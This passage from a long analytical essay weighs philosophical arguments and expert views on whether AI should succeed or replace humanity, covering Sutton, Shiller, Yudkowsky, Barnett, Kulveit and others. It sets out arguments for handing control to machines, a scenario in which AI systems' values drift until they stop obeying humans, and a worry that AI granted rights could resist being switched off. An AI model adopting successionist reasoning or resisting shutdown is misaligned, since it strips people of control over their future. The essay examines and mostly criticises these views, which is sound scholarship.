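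Sutton takes the point of view of the universe by dividing its history into four great stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. This may be a fair way to divide the past, but a large change is not always a good one. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs began a new stage in the history of life, and it would not have been wrong to try to stop it. The universe has no preferences, so anyone who tries to adopt its point of view has to supply their own standard, and Sutton seems to favour interesting and intelligent things.

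He thinks the current situation is "pretty bad", though he allows that humanity may be the best thing there has been so far. Patel replies with the example of early twentieth-century Russia, where someone tired of the tsar still had good reason to ask what the revolutionaries were planning before joining them. Humanity's record supports replacement only when combined with a forecast that machines will do better.

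Sutton predicts that the most intelligent things will gain power, but his own account of intelligence leaves open what they will do with it. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy, who defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel asks what reward a general learning machine would pursue, Sutton answers that the reward is arbitrary. A chess player's is winning, and a squirrel's might have to do with nuts, though he would add some reward for understanding the world better. His view that the reward is arbitrary is close to Bostrom's view of goals.

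Sutton's argument about entitlement is more appealing. He thinks it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go the way one wants, because other people want different futures and the result is conflict. He recommends working on goals closer to home, such as looking after one's family. But people who build superintelligent machines are also deciding everyone's future, so this call for modesty applies to them at least as much as to people who object. And an objector may be asking only that humanity not be replaced, which is much less than asking to control the whole future.

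Sutton also qualifies his view in ways his critics sometimes miss. He says that some forms of succession would be bad and that we should try to make the future good. Because he counts augmented humans as successors, his prediction could come true without anybody dying. He also thinks it very important that change be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with the four steps, because if succession is inevitable, nobody can prevent it by refusing. Perhaps he means that each person should be free to decide whether to become augmented. That would protect people only if those who declined could go on living as they liked.

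When Patel suggests giving AI good values, as parents try to do with children, Sutton asks whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel doubts it, but points out that parents teach honesty without settling what true morality is. Sutton's doubt weakens his own case a little. If no values are universal, his high opinion of designed intelligence is one person's preference about the future, and so is the view of someone who finds that future horrifying.

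### Machines as children

Sutton says we can choose to see intelligent machines as our offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or to see them as strangers and be horrified. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made the first choice decades earlier, in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He expected robots to inherit our knowledge and culture, though not our genes, and later wrote that we should give them every advantage and then bow out. His argument goes roughly like this:

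1. Intelligent machines will inherit much of what people know and value.
2. This inheritance would make them our descendants, just as genes make our biological children our descendants.
3. Good parents are glad to see their descendants take over.
4. So we should be glad to see machines take over.

The first premise is factual. No further fact about machines would settle the second, even though it looks biological, because it depends on whether culture or genes make a "real" descendant. An adopted child is as much a son or daughter as any other, which suggests that genes aren't essential, but her parents also love her and bring her up.

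The third premise is true of ordinary families, where parents grow old anyway and nobody dies *because* the children are doing well. Parents would feel differently if they learned that their son's success would require the deaths of all his cousins. Kinship with the newcomers isn't enough either. Patel observes that the Nazis were human, and that we would be very reluctant to hand over power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis.

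Paul Christiano, the AI alignment researcher who doubted the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, thinks comparing AIs to children is no more accurate than comparing them to companies, which people also create. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising its profits, or some number that had once stood for profits, and it isn't obvious that this would be worth anything. Whether a given AI is more like a child or a company depends on its goals, which AI researchers can help to find out.

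*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, which quotes Christiano's essay, replies that people are too pessimistic about unaligned AI (AI that isn't trying to do what humans want) because they picture a paperclip maximiser, or something with alien and random preferences, and so assume that a future run by such machines would have almost no value. The complaint is fair, because a machine could disobey us and still have an interesting life. But Moravec's argument requires showing that the machines will resemble children, which takes more than showing that they won't resemble paperclip maximisers.

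The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that making such beings could give our own lives more meaning. One reason is that they could provide what he calls a collective afterlife, the continued existence of human-like lives after we die. Many people would find their work rather pointless if they learned that nobody would be around in a hundred years. This may be a good reason to create artificial offspring, but it is no reason to stop having biological children.

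### Shiller's case for better lives

The most careful argument for extinction comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). It has four premises:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness.
2. We will be able to leave out our worst traits, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
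3. The land, energy and materials that people use could support artificial lives that are much better.
4. If later generations could have much better lives at a fairly small cost to us, we should accept that cost, even when our choice changes who will exist.

Shiller concludes that once such minds are possible, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them.

The first three premises are mostly factual, and a good engineer or neuroscientist would be better than most people at judging them. But deciding what is "morally relevant" takes a value judgment. Two experts could agree about everything an artificial mind can do and feel, and still disagree about whether being human is itself morally relevant.

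Shiller defends the fourth premise by comparing it with a principle most people accept, that it is wrong to gain a little ourselves when future generations lose far more. Climate change is an example. Energy policy affects where people live and whom they meet, so it also affects which children are born. Someone who suffers from a hotter climate two centuries from now may owe her existence to the policy that caused it. If her life is worth living, the policy hasn't made *her* worse off. If the policy was still wrong, it must be because it led to a worse future than we could have had. Shiller thinks we should choose a better future over an ordinary one for the same reason.

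One objection to this step is that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. Shiller replies that the distinction makes little sense when every option leads to different people existing. He adds that if harms to the distant future counted for much more than benefits, we could hardly do anything, because nearly every large policy will eventually harm somebody.

A better reply is that we may owe future people good lives without owing them the best possible lives. Suppose a couple have a healthy, happy daughter, but could have waited a year and had a different child who would have been even happier. Few people would say the couple did anything wrong. On this view, ruining the climate is wrong because it may leave people with lives that are not good enough, but we don't have to give way to machines just because their lives would be better than our grandchildren's. Shiller would presumably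 ask why the duty should stop at "good enough" when we could easily do better. The couple's case is some evidence that it does stop there.

He rules out forcing replacement on living people, and nobody would have to commit suicide. Instead, each generation would be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have artificial companions. He leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, and says only that stepping aside would be the good and decent thing to do. In a footnote, he finds it about as plausible that we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much and use resources that artificial minds could use better.

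He considers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection give human lives their depth. He answers that it would be an amazing coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of both, and that designers could build in whatever amount is best. The second is that medicine could improve human beings instead. He expects starting from scratch to be easier than repairing a body that nobody designed to be repaired, and says that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. The third is that a world without humans would be less diverse. He thinks artificial minds could differ from one another far more than people do, and adds that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities if diversity required it, so his argument no longer strictly requires extinction.

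The condition that replacement require little sacrifice is also weak. Most people care whether there will be people after them, and Danaher's collective afterlife is one explanation of why. If the end of humanity would make billions of living people feel that their efforts were futile, replacement would be a large sacrifice. Shiller thinks there is no weighty justification for this attachment, but losing something can hurt even if the attachment to it was unjustified. Artificial companions might console some of these people, but AI researchers have no special ability to predict how many.

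Shiller suggests that sceptics could deny that we will ever make conscious machines, or that we would know if we had. He thinks this position is reasonable but precarious for anyone who hates his conclusion, because it doesn't address the moral question. Someone whose only objection to replacement is that machines can't feel would have to drop that objection if a convincing theory of consciousness showed that they can.

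### Eight billion people or a trillion machines

A numerical example helps show how much depends on facts about minds. Suppose the available resources can support either 8 billion humans, each with a welfare of 1, or a trillion AI minds. The AI minds each have a welfare of 2 if they feel anything and 0 if they don't. The probability that they feel something is *p*.

Idris, who cares about joy wherever it occurs, might choose whichever option has the higher expected total welfare. The humans' total is 8 billion. The machines' expected total is 2 trillion multiplied by *p*, the probability that they will feel something. This exceeds the humans' total if *p* is more than 0.004. By that rule, Idris favours replacement unless he is at least 99.6 per cent sure that the machines will feel nothing.

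A person who counts only the welfare of people who already exist would ignore the machines' welfare completely. If living people would gain nothing from replacement, she never favours it, even when *p* is 1. Other rules fall in between:

| Rule | Favours replacement when |
|---|---|
| Highest expected total welfare | *p* is above 0.004 |
| The same, but each human counts as much as 50 machines | *p* is above 0.2 |
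| Highest expected average welfare | *p* is above 0.5 |
| Highest welfare for people who already exist | Never |

(The average counts a world where nobody feels anything as 0. If each human counted as much as 250 machines, no value of *p* would be high enough.)

Suppose that a consciousness researcher studies these machines for ten years and lowers her estimate of *p* from 0.9 to 0.1. If she wants the highest average welfare, or gives humans fifty times the weight, she will stop favouring replacement. If she adds up welfare, she will still favour it, and if she counts only existing people, she will still oppose it. Knowledge of minds can change her estimate of *p*, but she can't work out from *p* which of the four rules to use.

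Engineers can contribute too, because the threshold depends on how many minds the resources can support. If they could support only 10 billion AI minds, Idris would need *p* to be above 0.4. If they could support a quadrillion, he would need *p* to be above only four in a million. Some people see this as a reason to distrust his rule, since following it would mean sacrificing eight billion people who certainly have feelings for an almost negligible chance that some machines do. Idris can answer that the chance is small but the number of minds is enormous, and that anyone whose rule is to ignore small chances will sometimes ignore disasters. Philosophers haven't agreed on how to resolve this, and it's hard to see how a better understanding of neural networks could help them.

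### Benatar and extinction without heirs

Some people want humanity to end and don't care whether anything replaces it. The South African philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm, so it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity died out. His main argument compares existing with never existing:

1. If someone exists, her pain is bad and her pleasure is good.
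2. If she never exists, the absence of her pain is good, even though there is nobody to enjoy it.
3. If she never exists, the absence of her pleasure isn't bad, because there is nobody who misses it.
4. So never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage.

These premises are almost entirely value judgments, and their support comes from ordinary moral opinions. Most of us think it would be wrong to create a child who would live in constant agony, but that a couple who could have a happy child have no duty to do so. We also don't mourn the absence of happy people on Mars.

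The usual objection is that the second and third premises treat pain and pleasure differently for no good reason. If the absence of pleasure isn't bad unless someone is deprived of it, then the absence of pain shouldn't be good unless someone is relieved. Benatar can ask how else to explain why we have no duty to create happy children. One answer, which doesn't depend on whether happiness is worth creating, is that such a duty would interfere too much with people's lives.

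Benatar also argues that our lives are worse than we think, because we forget pain and compare ourselves with other people who are also in pain. That claim is partly factual, and Shiller cites Benatar's book to support a similar one. But Benatar would have to reject Shiller's conclusion. His own argument applies to anything that can feel, so creating a trillion happy machines would harm all of them. He also doesn't want anybody killed, because people who already exist usually have an interest in staying alive.

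A crude version of his view, on which only reducing suffering matters, gives a strange result in the example. Suppose that every life with feelings, human or artificial, contains one unit of suffering, which the welfare figures already take into account. Someone who holds the crude view compares 8 billion units for the humans with an expected *p* trillion units for the machines, so she prefers the machines when *p* is *below* 0.008. (She would prefer an empty planet to either.) If *p* is 0.006, she and Idris both vote for replacement. If researchers then prove that the machines feel nothing, Idris changes his vote, but she favors replacement more strongly because the machines would not suffer.

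### Preferring one's own kind

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher who has written against successionism, opposes replacing humanity because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She wouldn't agree to have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She doesn't expect strangers to prefer her family to theirs, but she expects nearly everyone to want their own descendants to exist, and thinks people can cooperate on that basis. She doesn't argue that only biological beings can matter morally, a claim she admits would be hard to justify.

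This objection doesn't depend on *p*. Panickssery could be certain that machines will feel more joy than we do and still not want them to replace us. She can accept that her distant descendants will be very different from her, as long as each generation comes from the last and endorses the next. To explain how this differs from replacement, she compares the evolution of chimpanzees into humans with a case in which chimpanzees farm llamas, and the llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Shiller's proposal is quite like the second case, though he would want humans to agree to it.

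He would reply that attachment to our own species is a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. The comparison isn't obviously right. We don't call a mother prejudiced for rescuing her own child from a fire before a stranger's. But we would condemn her if she let ten other children starve to pay for her son's piano lessons. So some partiality seems acceptable, within limits. The rule that counts each human as much as 50 machines gives partiality a definite weight, but it still justifies replacement if *p* is high enough. To reject replacement whatever *p* is, someone has to give humans a much greater weight, or hold that adding up the welfare of others can't outweigh a preference for one's own kind.

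Bernard Williams came close to the second position in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who arrive on Earth and conclude, perhaps correctly by their own standards, that things would go better without us. Williams thought the right response would be to ask which side you are on. He didn't believe that human beings are important to the universe, but he thought it just as confused to call them unimportant to it, since nothing is important to the universe. This also answers Sutton, because it suggests that the universe has no point of view for anyone to take.

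A more awkward problem for Panickssery is that the humans of the distant future are strangers. Loyalty to a sister rests on a shared life, which nobody has with a person born ten thousand years from now. Somebody might feel no closer to those people than to the machines that could exist in their place. Panickssery can answer that she cares about everyone in the generations leading to them, beginning with her own children. That seems to describe how most parents feel, but it gives a childless person with no particular affection for the species little reason to agree with her.

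People also have deep-rooted preferences that they try to resist, such as the desire to hurt those who cross them, so Panickssery needs to show not only that her preference comes from biology but that she still has it after thinking it over. Most people would probably say the same about loving their families, but not about wanting revenge. But reflection might also extend the preference to others. People come to love adopted children and dogs, and someone who had lived with an artificial mind for thirty years might come to count it as one of her own.

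### What would make a successor worthy

Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that the AI entrepreneur Daniel Faggella thinks the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humankind. His two main conditions are that the successor be conscious and that it keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. He would consider it a failure if an unfeeling paperclip maximiser inherited the Earth. He calls the whole range of powers that living things can acquire *potentia*, and he regards human love and happiness as tiny compared with what is possible.

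Whether a machine like this is possible, and how anyone could recognise one, are factual questions. The evaluative premise is that such a machine would deserve to direct the future more than we do. In the post *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether some beings might have a higher moral standing than humans, which most philosophers deny. Even if Faggella's successor had a higher standing, it wouldn't follow that it ought to replace us. Most people think humans have a higher standing than dogs, but very few conclude that dogs should die out.

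*Potentia* also shares a problem with most attempts to name one thing that makes the future valuable. Maximizing any single quality usually leaves out something else we care about. For instance, some people say they value complexity, but on one standard mathematical measure, the complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and random noise scores highest. A machine that kept acquiring new powers forever might be no more valuable than a disease that kept evolving new ways to spread. Requiring consciousness helps, but a mind in constant agony is conscious too, so Faggella has to say more about which experiences and powers are worth having.

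Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* gives a longer list of what might make a successor acceptable, including consciousness, art, science, philosophy, curiosity and being clearly divided into separate individuals. Millions of copies of one chatbot might be more like a hive mind than a nation. Some of these features would come with almost any goal. Even a paperclip maximiser has a reason to study physics, though it may have no reason to write music. An AI researcher could help establish which of these features a machine has, but her expertise wouldn't help her explain why it matters that there should be many minds instead of one.

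In *Joe Carlsmith*, an episode of Faggella's podcast, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a rival idea of the successor to present-day humanity, a wiser civilisation. AI would be a set of tools that could help us think more clearly, do better philosophy and become truer to what is good. Carlsmith can therefore agree with Sutton and Shiller that humanity as it is now shouldn't settle the future once and for all, without agreeing that something else should replace it. A successionist might object that human beings can become only so wise, however good their tools.

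Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes further than Carlsmith, arguing that we should let AI make most high-stakes decisions. The AI systems would have to be aligned, coherent and well tested, and their values would be able to change as they reflected on philosophy. The proposal doesn't involve human extinction. But if an AI's values can change, testing it beforehand is limited evidence of what its values will be later. The same is true of human societies, whose values have changed a great deal in the last three hundred years. The question is whether we have more reason to trust our own reflection than an AI's. People who expect reflection to lead everyone to the same values will be less worried about this.

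Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would probably be good successors, meaning that he would rather give them control of the world than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI. He guesses, with great uncertainty, that building one could recover about a quarter of the value we would otherwise lose by failing at alignment. He also warns against confusing our duties to a machine with reasons to want it as a successor. We might have a duty not to mistreat it because it can suffer, and still have no reason to be happy with what it would do with the galaxy. Companies will be able to make machines that are very good at seeming lovable, which will make this confusion even easier.

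Even so, Christiano would much prefer to build aligned AI first, because that would give people time to think before doing anything irreversible. The earlier example shows how strong this reason is for someone like Idris. Suppose *p* is 0.1. If Idris replaces humanity immediately, the expected total is 200 billion. If he waits until researchers have found out whether the machines can feel, he can replace humanity only if they can. The expected total is then 10 per cent of 2 trillion plus 90 per cent of 8 billion, or about 207 billion. So he should wait, as long as the delay reduces the value of the future by less than about 3.5 per cent.

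If the future could last for millions of years, a delay of a few centuries matters very little by itself. The main drawback is the risk that something goes wrong in the meantime, such as a war that destroys both the people and the machines. The calculation also assumes that researchers will eventually get an answer, and Shiller thinks it reasonable to doubt that they could. And if Sutton's first step is right, nobody can make everyone wait.

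## What individual AI experts have endorsed, and why some changed their minds

Experts have given their views on replacement in interviews, talks and blog posts, and at least one famous remark is known only from other people's recollections of a party. One person's history can show that a certain combination of knowledge and values exists. It can also show what a belief depended on, if the person dropped the belief when something else collapsed. It can't show how common the combination is, because the people we hear about are mostly those who said something striking. It is also poor evidence about causes, since nobody knows what Sutton, for example, would think of humanity's future if he had never worked on AI.

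### Three winners of the Turing Award

Sutton, Hinton and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio have all won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 award with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, and Sutton shared the 2024 award with Andrew Barto for work on reinforcement learning. If technical understanding of intelligence determined whether someone wants humanity replaced, these three should agree.

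Sutton has stated his view in talks and in his interview with Patel. He is a derived endorser because he gives reasons for welcoming succession and says some forms of it would be bad.

Hinton's forecast is a lot like Sutton's. At MIT Technology Review's EmTech Digital conference in May 2023, just after the news that he had left Google, he said it was "quite conceivable that humanity is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". He explained that digital minds couldn't have evolved by themselves, so biological ones had to come first and build them, and that the machines might then keep us for a while to run the power stations. He was explaining why he was worried, though these remarks alone could make him seem like a successionist.

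He made his preference clearer at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, where he suggested giving AI systems something like maternal instincts. He reasoned that a baby's control over its mother is the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He said that a machine that wasn't going to parent him was going to replace him.

Hinton also accepts a premise that many arguments for replacement need, that machines can be conscious. When the broadcaster Andrew Marr asked him on the British radio station LBC in January 2025 whether AI might already be conscious, he said he thought it was. Idris, who cares about joy wherever it occurs, would want to know whether these machines could be happy and how many of them the planet could support. Hinton still wants people to stay, so his opposition to replacement doesn't seem to rest on a belief that machines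 can't feel.

Hinton hasn't always acted on his worries. In Raffi Khatchadourian's New Yorker article *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), he tells Bostrom that he expects political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asks why he does the research, and Hinton answers that the prospect of discovery is too sweet. Joan, who works for an AI company and has made her peace with the outcome, has a similar attitude, although Hinton was thinking of oppression, not replacement. He also thought then that machines more intelligent than people were decades away. By 2023 he expected them sooner, and he began to warn the public.

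Bengio changed his forecast too. He had thought human-level AI was a distant prospect until he used ChatGPT, released in November 2022. In a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, he described looking at his small grandson and not knowing whether the boy would have a life in twenty years. Bengio changed what he worked on because of the new forecast, but his values need not have changed, since he presumably already wanted his grandson to live.

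Bengio is more cautious about machine consciousness than Hinton, who thinks machines may already be conscious. Bengio and Eric Elmoznino warn in *Illusions of AI consciousness* (2025) that people who believe AI systems are conscious may give them rights, perhaps including a right to go on existing, which would make a dangerous system harder to switch off. Neither Hinton nor Bengio wants machines to take our place, and both have signed public statements to that effect, including one in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

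The three men's technical beliefs differ. The success of large language models alarmed Hinton and Bengio, whereas Sutton thinks these models are the wrong way to build intelligence. Sutton may be calmer partly because he expects superintelligence to arrive later. But he doesn't mention timing in his reasons for welcoming succession, and unlike Hinton, who would be sorry whenever it came, he told Patel nothing to suggest that he would regret it coming early.

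### Larry Page and Elon Musk

The best-known story about a technology leader who favours machine successors comes second-hand, from the MIT physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017). Tegmark heard Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argue with Elon Musk at a party in Napa Valley. According to Tegmark, Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the result would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free and didn't try to stop or enslave them. Page also thought that life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. Musk kept asking how Page could be so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything we care about, and at times Page called him a "speciesist".

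Later accounts include the same insult but give different dates. A December 2023 New York Times article places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2015, while Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) places it at a birthday party in 2013. They may have argued more than once. Musk has told the story many times, partly to explain why he helped to found OpenAI, so he has a reason to make Page sound extreme. Page has said very little about it in public.

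If Tegmark remembers correctly, Page endorsed a future in which most life is digital because he thought that life should spread and that machines travel better than people. Tegmark doesn't report him saying that humans should die out, and someone could call another person "speciesist" while wanting people and machines to live side by side. The story is decent evidence that a man who understood the technology well, and could fund much of it, was enthusiastic about digital successors, but weak evidence about what he thought should happen to everyone else.

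In 2015 Musk was the one defending human beings, but in October 2026 he wrote the sentence about a "biological bootloader" that many readers took as an endorsement of replacement. Anyone who cites either man's view should give its date.

### An afternoon in San Francisco

Kylie Robison's Wired article *Inside the AI Party at the End of the World* (2025) describes a symposium called "Worthy Successor" for people interested in such ideas. About a hundred guests attended it in June, at a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. The host was Faggella, the entrepreneur who thinks AI should aim at a worthy successor to humanity. He said the guests included founders of AI companies, philosophers and people from the main Western AI laboratories. He told Robison that the large laboratories don't discuss the end of humanity because they have no incentive to.

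The guest list shows that some people in the industry will spend a Sunday afternoon hearing about successors to humanity, but not how many of them agreed with what they heard. People go to such events out of curiosity, to meet investors or to argue, and Robison went as a journalist. Some speakers also urged caution, and a guest could have agreed with those warnings while firmly opposing replacement. The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson warned that building AI without understanding consciousness is a dangerous gamble. Faggella himself said that the event wasn't promoting the destruction of mankind, and that if anything he wanted AI progress to slow down until people had agreed on a good direction.

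### How Yudkowsky stopped wanting just any superintelligence

Yudkowsky is now among the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone. As a teenager he wanted people to build superintelligence as fast as they could, and he described what changed his mind in a series of posts in 2008.

In 1997 Eliezer Yudkowsky believed, by some version of the moral-discovery argument, that a superintelligence would automatically do what was right. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* sets out another argument he had at the time, that building one was right even if he was unsure whether anything is right at all. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, all outcomes are worth zero, so that possibility makes no difference to any choice. We should therefore act as if life has a meaning, he concluded, and since humans have failed to find out what it is, we need a superintelligence to find it.

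Suppose some things really are right with probability *q*, and that building a superintelligence would then be 100 units better than not building it. If nothing is right, the difference is zero. The expected advantage of building it is therefore 100*q*, which is 10 units even when *q* is only 0.1. It never falls below zero, so the young Yudkowsky could ignore his doubts about whether anything is right.

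He argued that people who said a superintelligence would wipe out humanity must mean one of two things. Either wiping out humanity was right, which he saw no reason to believe, or nothing was right, in which case they had no grounds for objecting to his project. His endorsement was conditional and derived from his trust in the machine's judgment over his own. He didn't want people to die, but he was willing to let the machine decide.

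His first doubt came in 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls wondering whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them *even if life is meaningless*. If so, outcomes in a meaningless world aren't all worth zero to the people in them. Suppose that the machine would kill everyone if it found nothing right to do, and that the people killed would value this outcome at −50 units. The expected advantage of building it is now 100*q* − 50(1 − *q*). That is 85 units when *q* is 0.9, but −35 when *q* is 0.1, so he could no longer ignore the chance that he was wrong about morality.

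Yudkowsky was thinking about Brian Atkins, who was paying for his work and would probably prefer to stay alive whatever the truth about the meaning of life. He immediately saw that he could dismiss this concern, because if nothing is right, then it isn't right to respect anyone's preferences. But he didn't want to take Atkins's money on false terms, so he began to work out how programmers could give a machine a morality to fall back on if it failed to discover one.

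For a while he barely changed his plans. He had previously wanted "any superintelligence, as fast as possible", as he wrote in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, and had hoped for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. By 2001 he had given up on that project, but he still thought researchers should share their information freely, and he wanted to start programming as soon as the money came in. He thinks having a fallback made it easier to doubt his theory, because he could admit a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and later 20 per cent, without giving up hope for the world. It also slowed him down, because he never had to face the whole error at once.

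He finally gave up the belief while writing a science-fiction story. The plot included a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any mind behind it. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and this gave him a third thing that steered events. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he says this led him to the general idea of an *optimisation process*, meaning anything that pushes the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He now pictured a mind that, much like the planner described earlier, would steer towards something else if anyone changed its utility function.

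He then noticed, after six years, that his own early design would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy that nobody would ever use.

He was willing to risk humanity because he expected a superintelligence to find out what was right and do it. When he stopped expecting that, he stopped wanting just any superintelligence, and his account doesn't suggest that his values had to change. Idris would react the same way on learning that machines feel nothing.

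Understanding intelligence better doesn't always make people want to protect humanity. Yudkowsky once wanted superintelligence built whatever the consequences, because he was counting on it to be good. He lost that reason when he came to think that a general learning machine could have any reward. Sutton thinks so too, but it doesn't trouble him, because his reasons never depended on the machine being good.

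Yudkowsky wrote his account years after the events to teach readers how to reason, and a story in which clear thinking wins suits that purpose. He admits that he isn't sure of the order or year of some events, and that people who were there have already corrected him once. A reader who replied to the last post remembered the change as coming about a year earlier. This casts little doubt on his main claims, which are embarrassing to him and which he had little reason to invent.

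### Matthew Barnett and the two kinds of disempowerment

Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs. In 2025 he and his two co-founders published an essay, *The future of AI is already written*, which claims that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. Kulveit quotes this claim in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He thinks Barnett's views had changed a lot, citing a comment Barnett wrote about two years earlier.

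The earlier comment described how Barnett thought AI was most likely to go wrong. Companies automate more and more work until machines produce nearly everything. People retire and let AI systems run things, while keeping their titles. At first the systems are content to serve, but their values drift, and eventually they decide to stop listening to humans, who lose all their power or die out. Barnett thought this would be very bad and was fairly likely, though less likely than not. He had some hope that people could use AI to foresee and avoid the problem. Kulveit points out that the 2025 essay leaves out this hope and treats full automation as inevitable and good. He offers it as an example of clever people finding reasons to see themselves as heroes.

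Barnett replied that his views had changed, but by less than Kulveit thought. The old scenario is still his best guess about how things could go wrong. He says he chose his words badly at the time because he didn't distinguish between machines seizing power from humans by force, which he considers wrong, and people willingly transferring it through trade and law, which he thinks would probably be good, or at least not bad. He wants to speed up AI because he expects it to produce medical advances that save billions of lives, and he doesn't think a pause would do much to prevent a violent takeover.

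Barnett also said that it would be bad if the machines' lawful actions left a large share of humanity destitute and dying. He doesn't expect that, because he thinks automation will make it cheap to support everyone, for example through dividends, welfare payments and charity. By his own account, he endorses a peaceful transfer of power to machines, with people living comfortably afterwards. It would be unfair to say that he wants humanity to go extinct. His endorsement rests on the lives he hopes to save and on his forecast of abundance, and he might withdraw it if he saw good evidence that people without power don't stay comfortable for long.

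But his distinction doesn't fully resolve the puzzle about the old comment. In that scenario too, people hand over power willingly, and the trouble starts later, when the machines' values change. People who dislike the idea mostly fear what would happen after the transfer, which we can't judge from whether it began peacefully.

A similar argument, about control and not about wanting extinction, began in November 2026 with a report by Axios. It said some Anthropic employees close to Dario Amodei thought people should safely hand over authority to AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Amodei denied believing that people should "surrender human free will" and called the suggestion absurd, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

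### Whether successionism is a comfort

Kulveit has a general explanation of why people who build AI might come to favour replacement. Most of them know the basic argument that we might not stay in control of minds much more powerful than ours, but they are making AI more powerful and also want to think of themselves as good people. Kulveit calls this the "builder's dilemma". He adds several other discomforts, such as grief that human skills will become obsolete, and the wish to be on the winning side. He expects all this to be strongest among people close to AI development, and to grow as very powerful AI gets nearer.

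Successionism would relieve most of these discomforts together. An engineer who believes in it can see herself as a hero, with history on her side and a good future ahead. She doesn't have to invent it, because other people already express disgust at human cruelty, call machines our children and compare loyalty to humans with racism. Kulveit regards it as one of the less common ways to relieve the discomforts. An engineer can also tell herself that the risk is small, or that it is better for responsible people to build powerful AI first.

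Some of his examples don't fit very well. He includes a passage by the investor Marc Andreessen, who writes that people will always be the masters of technology and never its victims. A successionist would have to disagree with that.

Kulveit says he considers successionism false and dangerous, but his explanation of its appeal deliberately leaves its truth aside. A belief can be both comforting and correct. The explanation matters more when we are relying on a person's judgement than when we can check her reasoning. If an engineer's salary and self-respect both depend on successionism, her confidence in it is weak evidence for it. But we can assess Shiller's four premises directly, and they are no stronger or weaker because some people find them consoling.

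Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, raises the most serious objection in a comment below the post. He says that somebody could write much the same thing about "AI safety". A person who fears AI may enjoy feeling that he is one of the few who see the danger and that his work could save the world. Others could dismiss Hinton's warnings as the guilt of an old man. Ngo also thinks it bad form to explain opponents' views by their psychology before answering their arguments.

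Kulveit accepts that fear of AI spreads partly for reasons of this kind. But he thinks successionism especially needs explaining, because it doesn't help anyone predict events or solve practical problems. He says that questions about ultimate value are so hard that people can produce profound-sounding reasons for almost any answer, and that hardly any philosophers accept the versions of successionism he describes. These points don't distinguish successionism from its rivals as well as he needs them to, because the belief that humanity ought to continue doesn't help anyone predict events either, and people who hold it rarely get it from philosophers.

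The two cases differ in one way, which is that it's unpleasant to believe your grandchildren may die because of your life's work. That fear would have to bring strong rewards for someone to hold it for comfort. It might bring them within a group of friends who all admire one another for being worried.

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have both described their own reactions to AI risk in ways that give Kulveit some support. In a 2023 blog post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio says how painful it is to think that one's work could be very destructive, and how naturally people turn to reassuring arguments. When Hinton left Google, he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. So the discomfort is real, and believing the work was inevitable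 does ease it. But neither of them became a successionist. Bengio accepted that his work might be dangerous and changed the direction of his research, which also relieves the discomfort.

This explanation fits the successionists less well. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when few people in AI worried about the end of the world. The young Yudkowsky saw no danger in superintelligence, so he had no conflict to resolve. He blames a simpler error, which was asking whether he was *allowed* to believe the things he liked and whether he was *forced* to believe the things he didn't. Another participant in Barnett's exchange with Kulveit had the impression that the founders of Mechanize held similar views well before they started the company. If so, the job didn't create Barnett's opinion, though it may have made it harder to give up.

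Kulveit can fairly answer that he is explaining why an idea spreads, which doesn't require everyone to have come to believe it in the same way. To test his explanation, researchers would have to survey people before they joined an AI company and again some years later, and ask the same questions of people who knew as much about AI but worked elsewhere. If Kulveit is right, those who joined should move further than the others towards successionism, or towards one of the other comforting beliefs, and those who later quit should move back.

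## Surveys and tests of people: do ability and expertise go with particular values?

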